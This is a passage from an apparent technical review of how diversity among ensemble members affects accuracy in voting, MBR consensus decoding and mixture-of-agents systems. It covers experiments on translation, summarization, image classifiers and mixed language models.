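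We can still forecast a vote's accuracy from pairwise statistics if we assume how the errors are distributed. In *A diversity-aware model for majority vote ensemble accuracy*, Lim and Durrant (2020) assume that the number of votes follows a Pólya–Eggenberger distribution. This distribution describes draws from an urn where each ball drawn is returned with extra balls of the same colour, so one wrong vote makes the next more likely. They estimated the strength of this effect from a classical diversity measure and predicted majority-vote accuracy very well across different families of classifiers. The forecast depends on the assumption. For pools X and Y, where the pairwise correlation is 0, the distribution reduces to independent coin tosses and predicts a vote accuracy of 0.50 for both.

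The best number of voters depends on the distribution of the number of members that fail each question, and Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, shows that any number can be the best. Suppose that in a pool of five models, exactly one fails on each of 60% of the questions and exactly three fail on each of the other 40%. A randomly chosen member is right on 64% of the questions. A vote of three randomly chosen members is right on 72%, but a vote of all five is right on only 60%. Bax recommends estimating the distribution from test data and using it to calculate the error for each number of voters, because these estimates vary less than direct measurements of each vote's error.

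## Experiments that vary diversity among similarly trained models

In theory, diversity improves an ensemble if the members' quality stays the same, but diversity and quality usually change together among ready-made models. Researchers can largely separate them by training every member with the same architecture, data and procedure. These members differ only by chance and should be about equally good, so a gain must come from combining them. A more direct test is to train the members to disagree and see whether the ensemble improves.

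### Averaging over a model's weights

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It ends with one set of weights, θ, but many other sets would fit the same data about as well, and when data is scarce the final set may be a poor guide. Ordinary MBR decoding relies on the probability that this one set gives to each output *y* for an input *x*. Daheim and colleagues replace that probability with an average over a distribution *q* of plausible weights:

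$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_{y} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] u(y, y')$$

Consensus decoding selects the output most similar, on average, to what many plausible versions of the model would produce. Summing over either every possible text or every set of weights is infeasible, so the system draws a few sets of weights from *q*, each defining one ensemble member, and samples outputs from each member. Pooling and within-model scoring approximate this formula directly, and next-word averaging applies the same idea one token at a time.

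Computing the exact distribution of plausible weights is also infeasible. Daheim and colleagues compare three substitutes:

- Samples from one Gaussian. A training algorithm called IVON learns a mean and a variance for every weight, at nearly the same cost as ordinary training. The variance indicates how far the weight can move before the model gets noticeably worse. Four random draws give four close variants of one model.
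- Snapshots of one run. The members are versions of the model from different points in a single training run: the best version and three randomly chosen ones. This adds no training cost either.
- Separate runs. Four complete training runs start from different random values and go through the data in a different order. Researchers call the result a deep ensemble. It takes four times as much training.

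Separate training runs can end in different regions of good weights, while samples from one Gaussian all stay near the same solution, so the three methods should give different amounts of diversity.

Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B with LoRA, which leaves the original 2.5 billion weights fixed and trains about 0.9 million new ones. Members of the Gemma ensembles are therefore identical in all but a tiny fraction of their weights. They also trained small translation models from scratch, with 39 to 261 million weights.

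### Matching the budgets

In the fine-tuning experiments, every method made 1,600 comparisons, so the single model drew 40 candidates, each member drew 10 when candidates were pooled, and each member drew 20 when candidates were scored within each model. For the summarization dataset XSum, Daheim and colleagues halved the numbers of candidates, so each method made 400 comparisons.

They also timed the methods on E2E, a dataset for turning tables of restaurant facts into sentences. The single model took 6,226 seconds, pooling 5,880 and within-model scoring 6,299. With members from one Gaussian, pooling therefore takes no more time than using one model, in training or decoding.

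The single-model baseline uses the mean weights of the learned Gaussian, and its score is averaged over four training runs. The reported gains are therefore relative to the average member, with an equal number of comparisons. Runs that differ only in random seed should score nearly alike, so the best member probably scores only slightly above this baseline.

### What the additional members contributed

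The table gives the scores for pooling. The scores are BLEU for translation and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, for the other tasks.

| Task | Single model | Four samples from one Gaussian | Four separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned 2B model* | | | |
| IWSLT17, English to German | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| WMT18, Turkish to English | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
| XSum, news summaries | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
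| SAMSum, dialogue summaries | 46.17 | 46.40 | 46.71 |
| E2E, facts to text | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |
| *Trained from scratch, beam search* | | | |
| IWSLT14, German to English | 36.07 | 35.78 | 38.30 |
| WMT14, English to German | 27.53 | 27.52 | 28.99 |
| afroMT, English to Bemba | 19.70 | 19.46 | 21.28 |
| afroMT, English to Rundi | 26.67 | 26.38 | 28.19 |

In the fine-tuned models, samples from one Gaussian did almost as well as separate runs. The gains were largest on IWSLT17, at 1.16 BLEU points for the Gaussian samples and 1.51 for the separate runs. COMET, which was not used to choose the outputs, rose from 76.60 to 77.42 and 77.94 respectively. Using published work on how COMET differences relate to human judgement, Daheim and colleagues estimate a chance above 85% that people would recognise the ensemble's translations as better. On the other fine-tuning tasks the gains were below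 one point.

These gains also depend on how the single model was trained. A model trained with AdamW, the standard algorithm, scored 33.63 on XSum with the same MBR budget, higher than all of the ensembles, but on IWSLT17 it scored 19.93, well below them.

The bias–diversity identity applies directly to one fine-tuning task, STS-B, in which the model rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1 and MBR decoding returns the mean of the sampled ratings. The root mean squared error fell from 0.284 for the single model to 0.271 with Gaussian samples and 0.269 with separate runs. Changing the training algorithm made a larger difference, since the AdamW model had an error of 0.330.

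For the models trained from scratch, Gaussian samples gave no consistent gain. With beam search, they were slightly worse than the single model on all four datasets, though only by 0.01 points on WMT14, while separate runs gained 1.46 to 2.23 points. With random sampling, separate runs gained less, 0.40 to 1.50 points, and the changes from Gaussian samples ranged from −0.05 to 0.22 points.

Beam search outputs from a single model are very similar, which makes the contribution of separate training runs easy to see. Increasing the number of comparisons for one model from 400 to 1,600 changed its score by only 0.17 points on IWSLT14 and −0.03 on WMT14, so it had little left to gain from more of its own candidates. Candidates from a separately trained model were different enough to help.

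Daheim and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian works better for fine-tuning because LoRA trains so few weights that their variances are easier to estimate. They also suspect that fine-tuned runs end in the same region because they all begin from the same pretrained model, which would explain why separate runs have little advantage in fine-tuning.

The results for larger ensembles fit this account. On IWSLT14, adding more separate runs generally improved the translations. Adding more Gaussian samples had no effect with beam search. With random sampling, more samples helped next-word averaging, especially at 32 members, but within-model scoring stopped improving after four members.

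### Quality plotted against self-BLEU diversity

Daheim and colleagues then plotted the quality of these ensembles against their self-BLEU diversity in two settings. The first used models trained from scratch on IWSLT14, with beam search and next-word averaging. The second used the fine-tuned model on IWSLT17, with random sampling and within-model scoring. In both, more diverse ensembles had higher BLEU and COMET scores. Daheim and colleagues call the correlation clear but give no coefficient. The Gaussian samples were more diverse in the fine-tuned setting, where they helped, than in the from-scratch setting, where they did not.

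To raise diversity on purpose, they changed the temperature of the weight distribution. This is a different setting from the temperature of token sampling. IVON gives each weight the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}$$

Here *h* is how sharply the loss curves around the weight, δ is a small constant from training and λ is an inverse temperature. Lowering λ spreads the samples further from the mean, and cutting it to a quarter doubles the standard deviation of every weight. On the models trained from scratch, gradually lowering λ made the members more diverse and could improve the ensemble's translations. In some cases, snapshots of one run also improved on the plain Gaussian without extra training.

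This test is better evidence of a causal effect than the comparison between kinds of ensemble because it changes only one number in the method. The change probably makes each member slightly worse, since it moves the weights away from the best values found in training. If the ensemble still improves, it must gain more from diversity than it loses in member quality.

Less spread can work better, however. For the fine-tuned models, Daheim and colleagues trained with λ = 10⁷ but decoded with λ = 10⁹ because that performed better. By the formula, this makes the standard deviation ten times smaller than the one learned in training, so their best fine-tuned ensembles of Gaussian samples were less diverse than the method's default would have made them.

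The plot is limited evidence because it has few points from two datasets, and its ensembles differ in more than diversity. Separate runs contribute members with mean weights, while Gaussian samples are perturbed versions of the mean, so the members of the more diverse ensembles may also be individually better. The plot does not include the members' own scores, which would show whether they are. On IWSLT14, BLEU is the utility function, the evaluation metric and the basis of the diversity measure, so any quirk of BLEU affects all three. However, COMET shows the same trend there, and separate runs also improve COMET, from 76.76 to 78.01 with pooling and beam search. The problem is smaller on IWSLT17, where the utility was BERTScore.

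### Mixing prompted language models

Daheim and colleagues also pooled outputs from four ready-made models without further training: Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen-2 7B. They gave each model a short instruction and drew ten random samples from it per input. They describe this pooling as a crude approximation to drawing from the unknown distribution of plausible weights.

| Task | Average single model | Pooling | Within-model scoring |
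|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT17, two models (BLEU) | 24.59 | 26.66 | 26.02 |
| IWSLT17, three models (BLEU) | 24.59 | 29.12 | 26.50 |
| WMT19 Czech to English, two models (BLEU) | 28.65 | 30.60 | 30.25 |
| XSum, three models (ROUGE-1) | 26.99 | 28.27 | 27.43 |

Pooling three models gained 4.53 BLEU points, about twice the largest gain from separate training runs. But this gain is measured against the average single model, which used 100 comparisons while the pool used 900. In the from-scratch experiments with random sampling, quadrupling a single model's comparisons added 0.84 points on IWSLT14, so part of the gain must come from the extra comparisons. The three models may also differ in quality by several points, and Daheim and colleagues do not report how the pool compares with the best of them.

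Daheim and colleagues chose the models for each task by inspecting their outputs. They left Gemma out of the Czech task because it sometimes answered in Czech, and Mistral out of XSum because its summaries were too long. This screening was sensible, but the results cover only mixtures of models that passed it. Daheim and colleagues did not measure the diversity of these mixtures, so the experiment cannot show whether the more diverse ones gained more.

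### Training classifiers to disagree

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether ensembles improve when training encourages more diversity than separate runs already produce. They used 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four networks of the same architecture. Each ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest average.

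Abe and colleagues measure diversity by the Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. This equals the gain over the mean member, in cross-entropy. In one of their four methods, all the networks train together to minimise

$$\text{average member loss} + \gamma \times \text{Jensen gap}$$

When γ is 0, the formula contains only the members' own losses, which is the same as training each network separately. A negative γ rewards the networks for differing, and a positive γ penalizes them for it. At γ = −1 only the loss of the averaged prediction is left, so the formula no longer rewards a network for performing well on its own. The other three methods reward either the variance of the members' probabilities for the correct class or one of two versions of a standard distance between probability distributions.

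The experiments used small networks, such as ResNet 8, which make many uncertain or wrong predictions, and large ones, such as ResNet 18, which are usually right and very confident. Abe and colleagues compared each ensemble with a standard deep ensemble of the same architecture.

| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
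| Penalising disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82, no change in 40%, better in 4% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ensemble of three ResNet 18 networks had an accuracy of 71.49% with standard training. Rewarding disagreement lowered accuracy to 71.10% at γ = −0.5 and 70.16% at γ = −0.9. A small penalty on disagreement (γ = 0.1) gave 71.37%, almost the same as standard training.

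Rewarding disagreement during training made the members more diverse on test images, roughly in proportion to the size of the reward. In large networks, it increased the ensemble's gain over its average member but made the ensemble less accurate, because the members lost more accuracy than averaging recovered.

These results do not contradict those of Daheim and colleagues. Their translation experiments improve on a single model by using a deep ensemble from separate runs, while the image experiments use such an ensemble as the baseline. Chance differences between runs can make an ensemble better than a single model, even if deliberately adding more differences makes the ensemble worse.

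### Why forced disagreement hurts confident models

Suppose four ensemble members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can become noticeably more diverse only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. If one drops to 0.59, the average falls to 0.89. Suppose instead that all four are wrong and give the correct class only 0.10. If one rises to 0.50, the average rises to 0.20.

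| Probabilities for the correct class | Average member loss | Ensemble loss | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.59 | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.900 | 1.609 | 0.291 |

Forced disagreement raises diversity on both questions, but it makes the ensemble worse on the one it had right and better on the one it had wrong. It would be useful if it affected only the ensemble's mistakes. Training cannot limit it to those mistakes, because that would require a perfect error detector.

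Abe and colleagues checked which predictions the reward had changed. Most of the test images on which the members had become most diverse were already classified correctly by a standard ensemble. This was true for small networks, large networks and random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Small networks can still gain because they make many uncertain or wrong predictions, where more diversity can help.

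If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when predictions have no upper limit. In regression, where a network predicts a number, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that even large regression networks could benefit from a reward for diversity. Classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, were also harmed less.

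It is less clear why penalizing disagreement is often harmless for large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that making the members agree reduces their random variation, much as making a network larger does, but they leave this as an open problem.

The argument should carry over to language models when a question has one correct short answer and the models are usually right. It applies less well to translation, where two members can produce different good translations of the same sentence. Self-BLEU diversity can therefore rise without either member becoming worse. This may partly explain why a wider Gaussian could help in the translation experiments, although no one has tested this directly.

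### Diversity that costs no accuracy

Some kinds of diversity do not require worse members. Abe and colleagues used networks with 31 different architectures for CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 92 for ImageNet. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks with similar individual performance. For comparison, they formed 22 CIFAR10 ensembles and 3 ImageNet ensembles, each from four networks with the same architecture.

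At the same average member performance, the mixed ensembles were generally somewhat better, which supports the view that diversity helps when nothing else changes. But the best ensembles overall combined the strongest networks, whose predictions were nearly identical. Using stronger members improved the ensembles much more than mixing architectures did. Abe and colleagues call this an opportunity cost, because someone who picks members for diversity gives up the chance to pick better ones.

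The relationship between diversity and ensemble quality also depended on the size of the members. In random forests, deeper trees increased both diversity and quality, so the most diverse forest was also the best. When Abe and colleagues made ResNets wider or deeper, the ensembles kept improving, but diversity rose only up to a certain size and then fell. Quality would therefore correlate positively with diversity among small networks and negatively among large ones, so a positive correlation in one size range cannot be assumed to hold in another.

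Giving the same language model different instructions is an easy way to vary diversity. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach tested this in a mathematics competition for AI systems, with three models, more than 23 experiments and 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nitarach gave the voters structurally different reasoning strategies to make their errors less alike. None of the strategies helped, because random sampling at a high temperature already made the errors different enough, and the weaker prompts reduced the accuracy of each attempt more than they reduced the correlation between errors. A small benefit would be hard to detect with only 50 problems, but the reported trade-off is the same as in the image experiments.

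Rewording the question may reduce accuracy less than prescribing a weaker strategy. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, gave one model several framings of the same yes-or-no question and took a majority vote. On three datasets, this consistently did better than a vote among different models. The vote among different models usually scored between its best and worst members. Because they compared two sources of diversity, their results do not show how much either would gain over the same model answering an unchanged question many times.

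### Spreading out one model's errors

Forcing disagreement does harm by changing right answers. *D-FUSEr* (Baek, Estornell and colleagues, 2026) changes only how the wrong answers are distributed across repeated samples from one model. A mistake that the model tends to repeat can win the vote, but when its mistakes are scattered, the correct answer can win even if the model is usually wrong.

Suppose two versions of a model each answer a question correctly in 40% of their samples. The first gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, while the second splits that 60% evenly among three wrong answers.

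| | One common mistake | Three different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement rate between two samples | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Double-fault rate | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Chance that two samples give the same answer | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy of a vote over three samples, ties broken at random | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of a vote over very many samples | 0 | 1 |

The vote over many samples goes from always wrong to always right, although the model is no more accurate. Measures based only on whether answers are right or wrong do not change, but CAPA would. The improvement would disappear if the correct answer needed more than half of the votes.

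Baek and colleagues train a model with a "diverse failure reward", which favours disagreement among its errors. They prove that one model has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher expected accuracy under voting. They extend the argument to methods in which a model repeatedly revises its answer, where confidence in a common mistake can prevent it from considering alternatives.

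Their other method, anti-votes, adjusts the vote count without changing the model's errors. Along with its answer, the model names the mistake it expects to be most common, and the system can then give that answer less weight. Suppose six of ten samples give the wrong answer, 15, and four give the correct answer, 12. If eight samples name 15 as the likely mistake and two name 12, subtracting half a vote for each leaves 15 with 2 votes and 12 with 3. This works only if the model names the tempting wrong answer as the likely mistake more often than it names the right answer. Baek and colleagues identify conditions under which anti-votes are certain to improve the vote.

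In tests on three model families and four benchmarks, both methods substantially improved the results of voting and repeated revision without lowering single-sample accuracy. This is the main difference from the rewards in the image experiments, which increased diversity but lowered the accuracy of individual members.

### From cause to unrelated models

Separate training runs come close to a randomised experiment because the members differ only in random seed. The gain that Daheim and colleagues found over a single model with the same number of comparisons is therefore very likely an effect of combining several models. It is less certain that the gain comes from the kind of difference that self-BLEU diversity measures, because that diversity is a by-product of how the members were made, and only their temperature test adjusts it within a single method.

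The rewards for disagreement set diversity directly, but they also change member quality. They therefore show the total effect of asking for more diversity, which someone designing a training method needs to know, but cannot isolate the effect of diversity alone. *D-FUSEr* keeps single-sample accuracy steady, so it gives cleaner evidence about cause. Kim cites it as a case in which changing the distribution of errors improved the vote, and contrasts it with diversity scores for existing models, which largely reflect how capable the models are. However, a reward that provably rises and falls with voting accuracy is almost a measure of the outcome itself. Training on it shows that a model can learn to do better under voting, but not that an ordinary diversity score would have predicted which ensemble gains most.

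Applying these results to unrelated models requires further assumptions. Members from the same training procedure are about equally good, so higher diversity between them, as measured by self-BLEU, is unlikely to come from one member's poor translations, though it may when the models are unrelated.

Experiments with similar models could also understate the gain from combining unrelated ones, because similar models tend to share the systematic errors that averaging cannot remove. In the image experiments, mixed architectures gained somewhat more than copies of one architecture, but all the models had learned from the same kind of labelled images, and Abe and colleagues had grouped them by performance. Daheim and colleagues also removed the models that performed badly before they mixed the prompted models. Neither experiment included a clearly weaker member, so neither tested the case where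 high disagreement is most likely to be misleading.

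## Experiments that mix different models

Unlike the mixtures that Daheim and colleagues screened, a pool of models from different developers often includes some that are clearly weaker. Their outputs can also differ most from the rest. Experiments with such pools test whether the added diversity makes up for the lower quality.

### Translation systems from sixteen laboratories

*An Empirical Study on Computing Consensus Translations from Multiple Machine Translation Systems* (Macherey and Och, 2007) describes an early test that used a method very close to MBR decoding, with sentence-level BLEU as the utility function. The test used Chinese-to-English translations that 16 research groups submitted to a 2006 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each group's system supplied one translation per sentence.

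The individual systems' BLEU scores ranged from 15.21 to 32.10. Macherey and Och combined each system with the next two in the ranking, which gave 14 groups of three. Ten groups scored higher than their best member, by 0.30 to 1.16 points, and eight of these gains were statistically significant. When Macherey and Och combined the best system with the two worst, the result scored 8.54 points below the best system alone.

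| Systems, by rank | Members' BLEU | Self-BLEU diversity | Consensus BLEU | Gain over the mean member | Gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 32.10, 31.71, 29.59 | 73 | 32.97 | +1.84 | +0.87 |
| 14, 15, 16 | 17.42, 17.20, 15.21 | 90 | 18.45 | +1.84 | +1.03 |
| 1, 15, 16 | 32.10, 17.20, 15.21 | 88 | 23.55 | +2.05 | −8.54 |

The diversity and mean-member columns are calculated from the scores that Macherey and Och report. The last two groups are about equally diverse, but one gains a point over its best member and the other loses more than eight. The gain over the mean member does not show this difference, since it is largest for the group that did worst. The experiments used BLEU both to choose and to score the translations, so the small gains may be inflated, but that bias cannot explain a large loss.

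Giving the systems different weights prevents most of the damage from including weaker ones. With equal weights, the consensus score peaked at 33.44 for the four best systems and fell to 32.51 with all 16. With weights learned on separate sentences, all 16 systems together scored 33.62. But the best weighted combination was not significantly better than the four best systems with equal weights, so the weaker systems added little.

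Macherey and Och then varied similarity while keeping the members of each group about equally good. They trained 60 systems of one kind on random samples of the same corpus, ten for each sample size, and combined each set of ten. Systems trained on 5% of the corpus had an average BLEU overlap of 40 with each other, and combining them raised the score from 27.82 to 29.51. Systems trained on the whole corpus had an average overlap of 79, and combining them raised the score only from 33.90 to 34.03. Less training data also made the systems worse, so part of the larger gain may come from having more errors to correct.

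They concluded that the systems should be of similar quality and almost uncorrelated. By "correlation" they mean the BLEU overlap between outputs, not the correlation of errors. They recommend an overlap of at most 30, but the lowest overlap between any two systems in the training experiment was 38, so that experiment does not test the recommended range. They also expect consensus to fail if outputs overlap by less than about 5, because there may be nothing to agree on and the choice will be hardly better than random.

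### Mixture-of-agents

A system can ask another model to write a new output instead of choosing an existing one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind. Several models, called proposers, answer the same instruction independently. An aggregator model then receives the instruction and all the proposals, and is prompted to assess them critically and write a single better answer instead of copying one. The method can have several layers, in which each model writes a new answer after reading all the answers from the previous layer, and a single aggregator writes the final answer.

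Consensus decoding must return one of the proposals and favours content that they share, but an aggregator can keep a useful detail that appears in only one. In one example, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The evaluator gave the proposal from the model WizardLM a score of 0.99 and every other proposal 0.35 or less. The aggregator's answer included WizardLM's detail that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, and it also scored 0.99. Unusual details would probably have lowered the similarity score of WizardLM's proposal.

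The result depends heavily on the aggregator. With the same six proposers, the score was 61.3 when Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote the final answer and 41.5 when dbrx-instruct did. WizardLM was the strongest of the six models on its own but reached only 52.9 as an aggregator.

Wang and colleagues tested three layers of six open models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 realistic instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for length. The layered models scored 65.1, compared with 57.5 for GPT-4o, the previous leader.

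Their case for diversity rests on a comparison between several proposers and one proposer sampled repeatedly, with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator.

| Number of proposals | All from different models | All from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

Different models did better than one repeated model in every row, and Wang and colleagues concluded that a larger number of diverse models can improve performance. The repeated model appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which scored the same 56.7 as proposer in another of their tests. In that test, WizardLM scored 63.8 as proposer, more than the six different models together. The advantage of diversity therefore depended on which single model they compared against.

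### Six samples from the strongest model

Li and colleagues compared a mixture of six different models with Self-MoA, which gives six answers from the strongest proposer, WizardLM, to the same aggregator. Self-MoA scored 65.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the mixture scored 59.1. Wang and colleagues had reported 61.3 for that mixture, which would make the difference smaller. A three-layer mixture scored 65.4 but needed 13 model calls, while Self-MoA used seven.

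Li and colleagues also replaced the aggregator's writing step with universal self-consistency, in which a model reads all the answers and returns the most consistent one. This is close to consensus decoding, with a language model in place of the similarity function.

| | Six different models | Six samples from WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a single answer | 37.3 | 53.1 |
| Model returns the most consistent answer | 53.8 | 60.2 |
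| Model writes a new answer | 59.1 | 65.7 |

Samples from the strongest model beat answers from six different models by about the same margin whether the system selects one of the answers or writes a new one. Selecting from the six different models' answers gained 16.5 points over the models' mean score but only 0.7 over WizardLM, the best of them. Selecting from six WizardLM answers gained 7.1 points.

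A second set of experiments used three models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the best at MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite at CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs), and Qwen2-Math-7B at MATH (competition problems). Li and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of these models, each with six proposals, and compared them with six samples from the best model for the task. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the aggregator throughout.

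| Task | Best specialist, one answer | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six samples from the best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.16 | 68.90 | 69.01 |
| CRUX | 49.51 | 47.00 | 50.75 |
| MATH | 69.57 | 67.62 | 68.42 |

The specialist's samples beat every mixture on every task, even though the table shows the best mixture for each task, chosen in hindsight. On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixtures were also worse than a single answer from the specialist. The aggregator was partly responsible on MATH, where its result from six of the maths model's samples was worse than one sample alone. The score rose to 69.80 when the maths model was the aggregator.

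This design requires knowing which model suits the task. Someone who does not know that may reasonably prefer a mixture.

### Quality and diversity in one regression

To measure the trade-off, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments with these three models. They changed the proportions of the models among the six proposals and set the sampling temperature to five values between 0.5 and 1.2, which gave about 70 mixtures per task. For each task they then fitted

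$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

Here *t* is the accuracy of the aggregated answers, *q* is the proposers' average accuracy, and *d* is diversity, measured as the Vendi score of the six proposals averaged over prompts. Both *q* and *d* are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficients α and β give the change in accuracy, in points, when quality or diversity rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

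| Task | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Share of variation explained (*R*²) | α/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 ± 0.18 | 1.84 ± 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| CRUX | 4.55 ± 0.46 | 1.42 ± 0.46 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| MATH | 4.72 ± 0.42 | 2.84 ± 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Both coefficients are positive on every task, so diversity did help among mixtures of equal quality. The last column shows how much diversity must increase to make up for using weaker models. On CRUX, it must rise by 3.2 standard deviations to offset a drop in quality of one standard deviation. The best mixtures had high quality and relatively low diversity, because the two moved in opposite directions across the available mixtures.

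For each task, all the points come from the same three models, aggregator and questions, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger than the printed margins. The regression also predicts final accuracy rather than the gain over a baseline. Better proposers raise final accuracy almost by definition, so a large α does not show that they gain more from aggregation.

Li and colleagues tried a measure of quality that starts from the strongest member's accuracy and penalises the others' gaps less heavily than an average does. If half of the proposals come from a model 30 points weaker than the best, average quality falls by 15 points, but one version of this measure falls by only 7.5. Using it instead of average accuracy raised *R*² from 0.77 to 0.88 on MMLU and from 0.69 to 0.75 on CRUX, as we would expect if the aggregator relies more on the better proposals. It lowered *R*²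 from 0.76 to 0.72 on MATH, where Li and colleagues suspect that the aggregator was too weak at mathematics to recognise the better proposals.

### Cases where mixing helped

Li and colleagues looked for conditions that favour a mixture. They first combined the three tasks into one and assumed that the system does not know which task a question comes from, so no specialist can be best on all three tasks. The best single-model choice was six samples from DeepSeek-Coder, with an average score of 59.69. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 did worse.

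They also paired two models with nearly the same accuracy on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 66.40 and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at 66.16. Three samples from each gave 70.73, which is higher than six samples from Qwen (69.01) but lower than six from Llama (71.27). The two models were not equally useful as proposers, even though their single answers were about equally accurate.

Adding a second model helped most clearly when the first had already supplied many samples. After 30 answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct had been aggregated in sequence, adding answers from Llama, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5%. Samples from one model become more repetitive as they accumulate, so a second model of similar quality can help more.

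*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports stronger evidence for mixing models. On a benchmark of formal logic questions, a mixture of three models beat the best single model with the same number of agents, even when the single model's agents had different prompts. This is a demanding baseline, but the comparison covers only one benchmark.

### Votes among unequal models

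These experiments used a language model to combine the answers. Chen instead tested plain majority votes, using 15 models from nine developers that were current in mid-2026. Chen compared the vote of each of the 455 possible groups of three models with the group's best member, both on a mix of four easier benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. The best model scored 0.923 on the easier mix and 0.850 on MMLU-Pro.

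The vote was worse than the best member by 0.02 on average on the easier mix and by 0.10 on the harder test. Chen attributes this to weaker models outvoting a stronger one, as theory predicts when the weaker models are too inaccurate for a vote to help.

Chen also fitted a regression to test whether groups with less correlated errors gained more, controlling for accuracy. On the harder test, the estimated slope was +0.13 per unit of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the average error correlation. At that slope, lowering the correlation by 0.1 would add about 1.3 percentage points to the gain. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.07 to +0.34, so the data are compatible with a small harmful effect, no effect, or a useful benefit. Even if the estimate is correct, reducing the pool's mean correlation of 0.38 to zero would add about 5 points, which would offset only half of the average loss.

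The interval is wide because 455 groups contain much less information than 455 separate experiments. Each model belongs to 91 of the groups, so one unusual model affects a fifth of the data. Chen allowed for this by leaving out one model at a time and measuring how much the slope changed. Treating the groups as independent gives an interval about three times too narrow.

The direction of the slope is also unclear. Chen describes the gain as rising when correlation falls in the main analysis, but describes the slope in this pool as running the other way when discussing the later test with similar models. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish either direction.

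### Why matching quality changes the result

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a simple formula for when a diverse team can beat its best model. Let *M* be the average quality of the members' outputs, *B* the average quality of the best member's outputs, and *O* the quality that an oracle would reach by taking the best output every time. A random choice scores *M* and a perfect one scores *O*. To match the best member, a selection method must cover this share of the distance between them:

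$$s^* = \frac{B - M}{O - M}$$

Suppose *M* is 0.70, *B* is 0.80 and *O* is 0.90. The method must cover half of the distance from *M* to *O* to match the best member. If the members are equally good, *B* equals *M* and the required share is zero, so any method that does better than a random choice also beats the best member. Adding a weak but very different model may raise *O* a little, but it lowers *M* and can make the required share much larger.

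The formula fits the translation results of Macherey and Och, who also report the oracle's score for each group. (The shares below are approximate, because BLEU scores for a whole test set are not averages over sentences.)

| Systems, by rank | Share needed to match the best member | Share that consensus covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 13% | 25% |
| 14, 15, 16 | 12% | 28% |
| 1, 15, 16 | 88% | 17% |

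Consensus was only somewhat worse at choosing in the third group than in the other two. The main difference was the share it needed.

In the second test, Chen removed most of the quality gap by using six models with MMLU-Pro accuracies between 0.74 and 0.865. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42. The baseline was repeated sampling from the best single model, whose samples had an error correlation of 0.80. With three answers on each side, the mixed models were more accurate than the baseline by an average of 0.027 over 60 random splits of the samples, with a range of 0.010 to 0.050. This comparison is stricter than the one for the 455 groups because the baseline also benefits from drawing several answers.

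The 60 divisions show that the result does not depend on one lucky division, but they reuse the same models and questions, so it may not hold for other models. An earlier single division gave an advantage of 0.055, larger than any of the 60, and Chen reports the average instead. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage fell to 0.020 and was not statistically significant. A different way of aggregating the answers also gave a smaller, non-significant gain.

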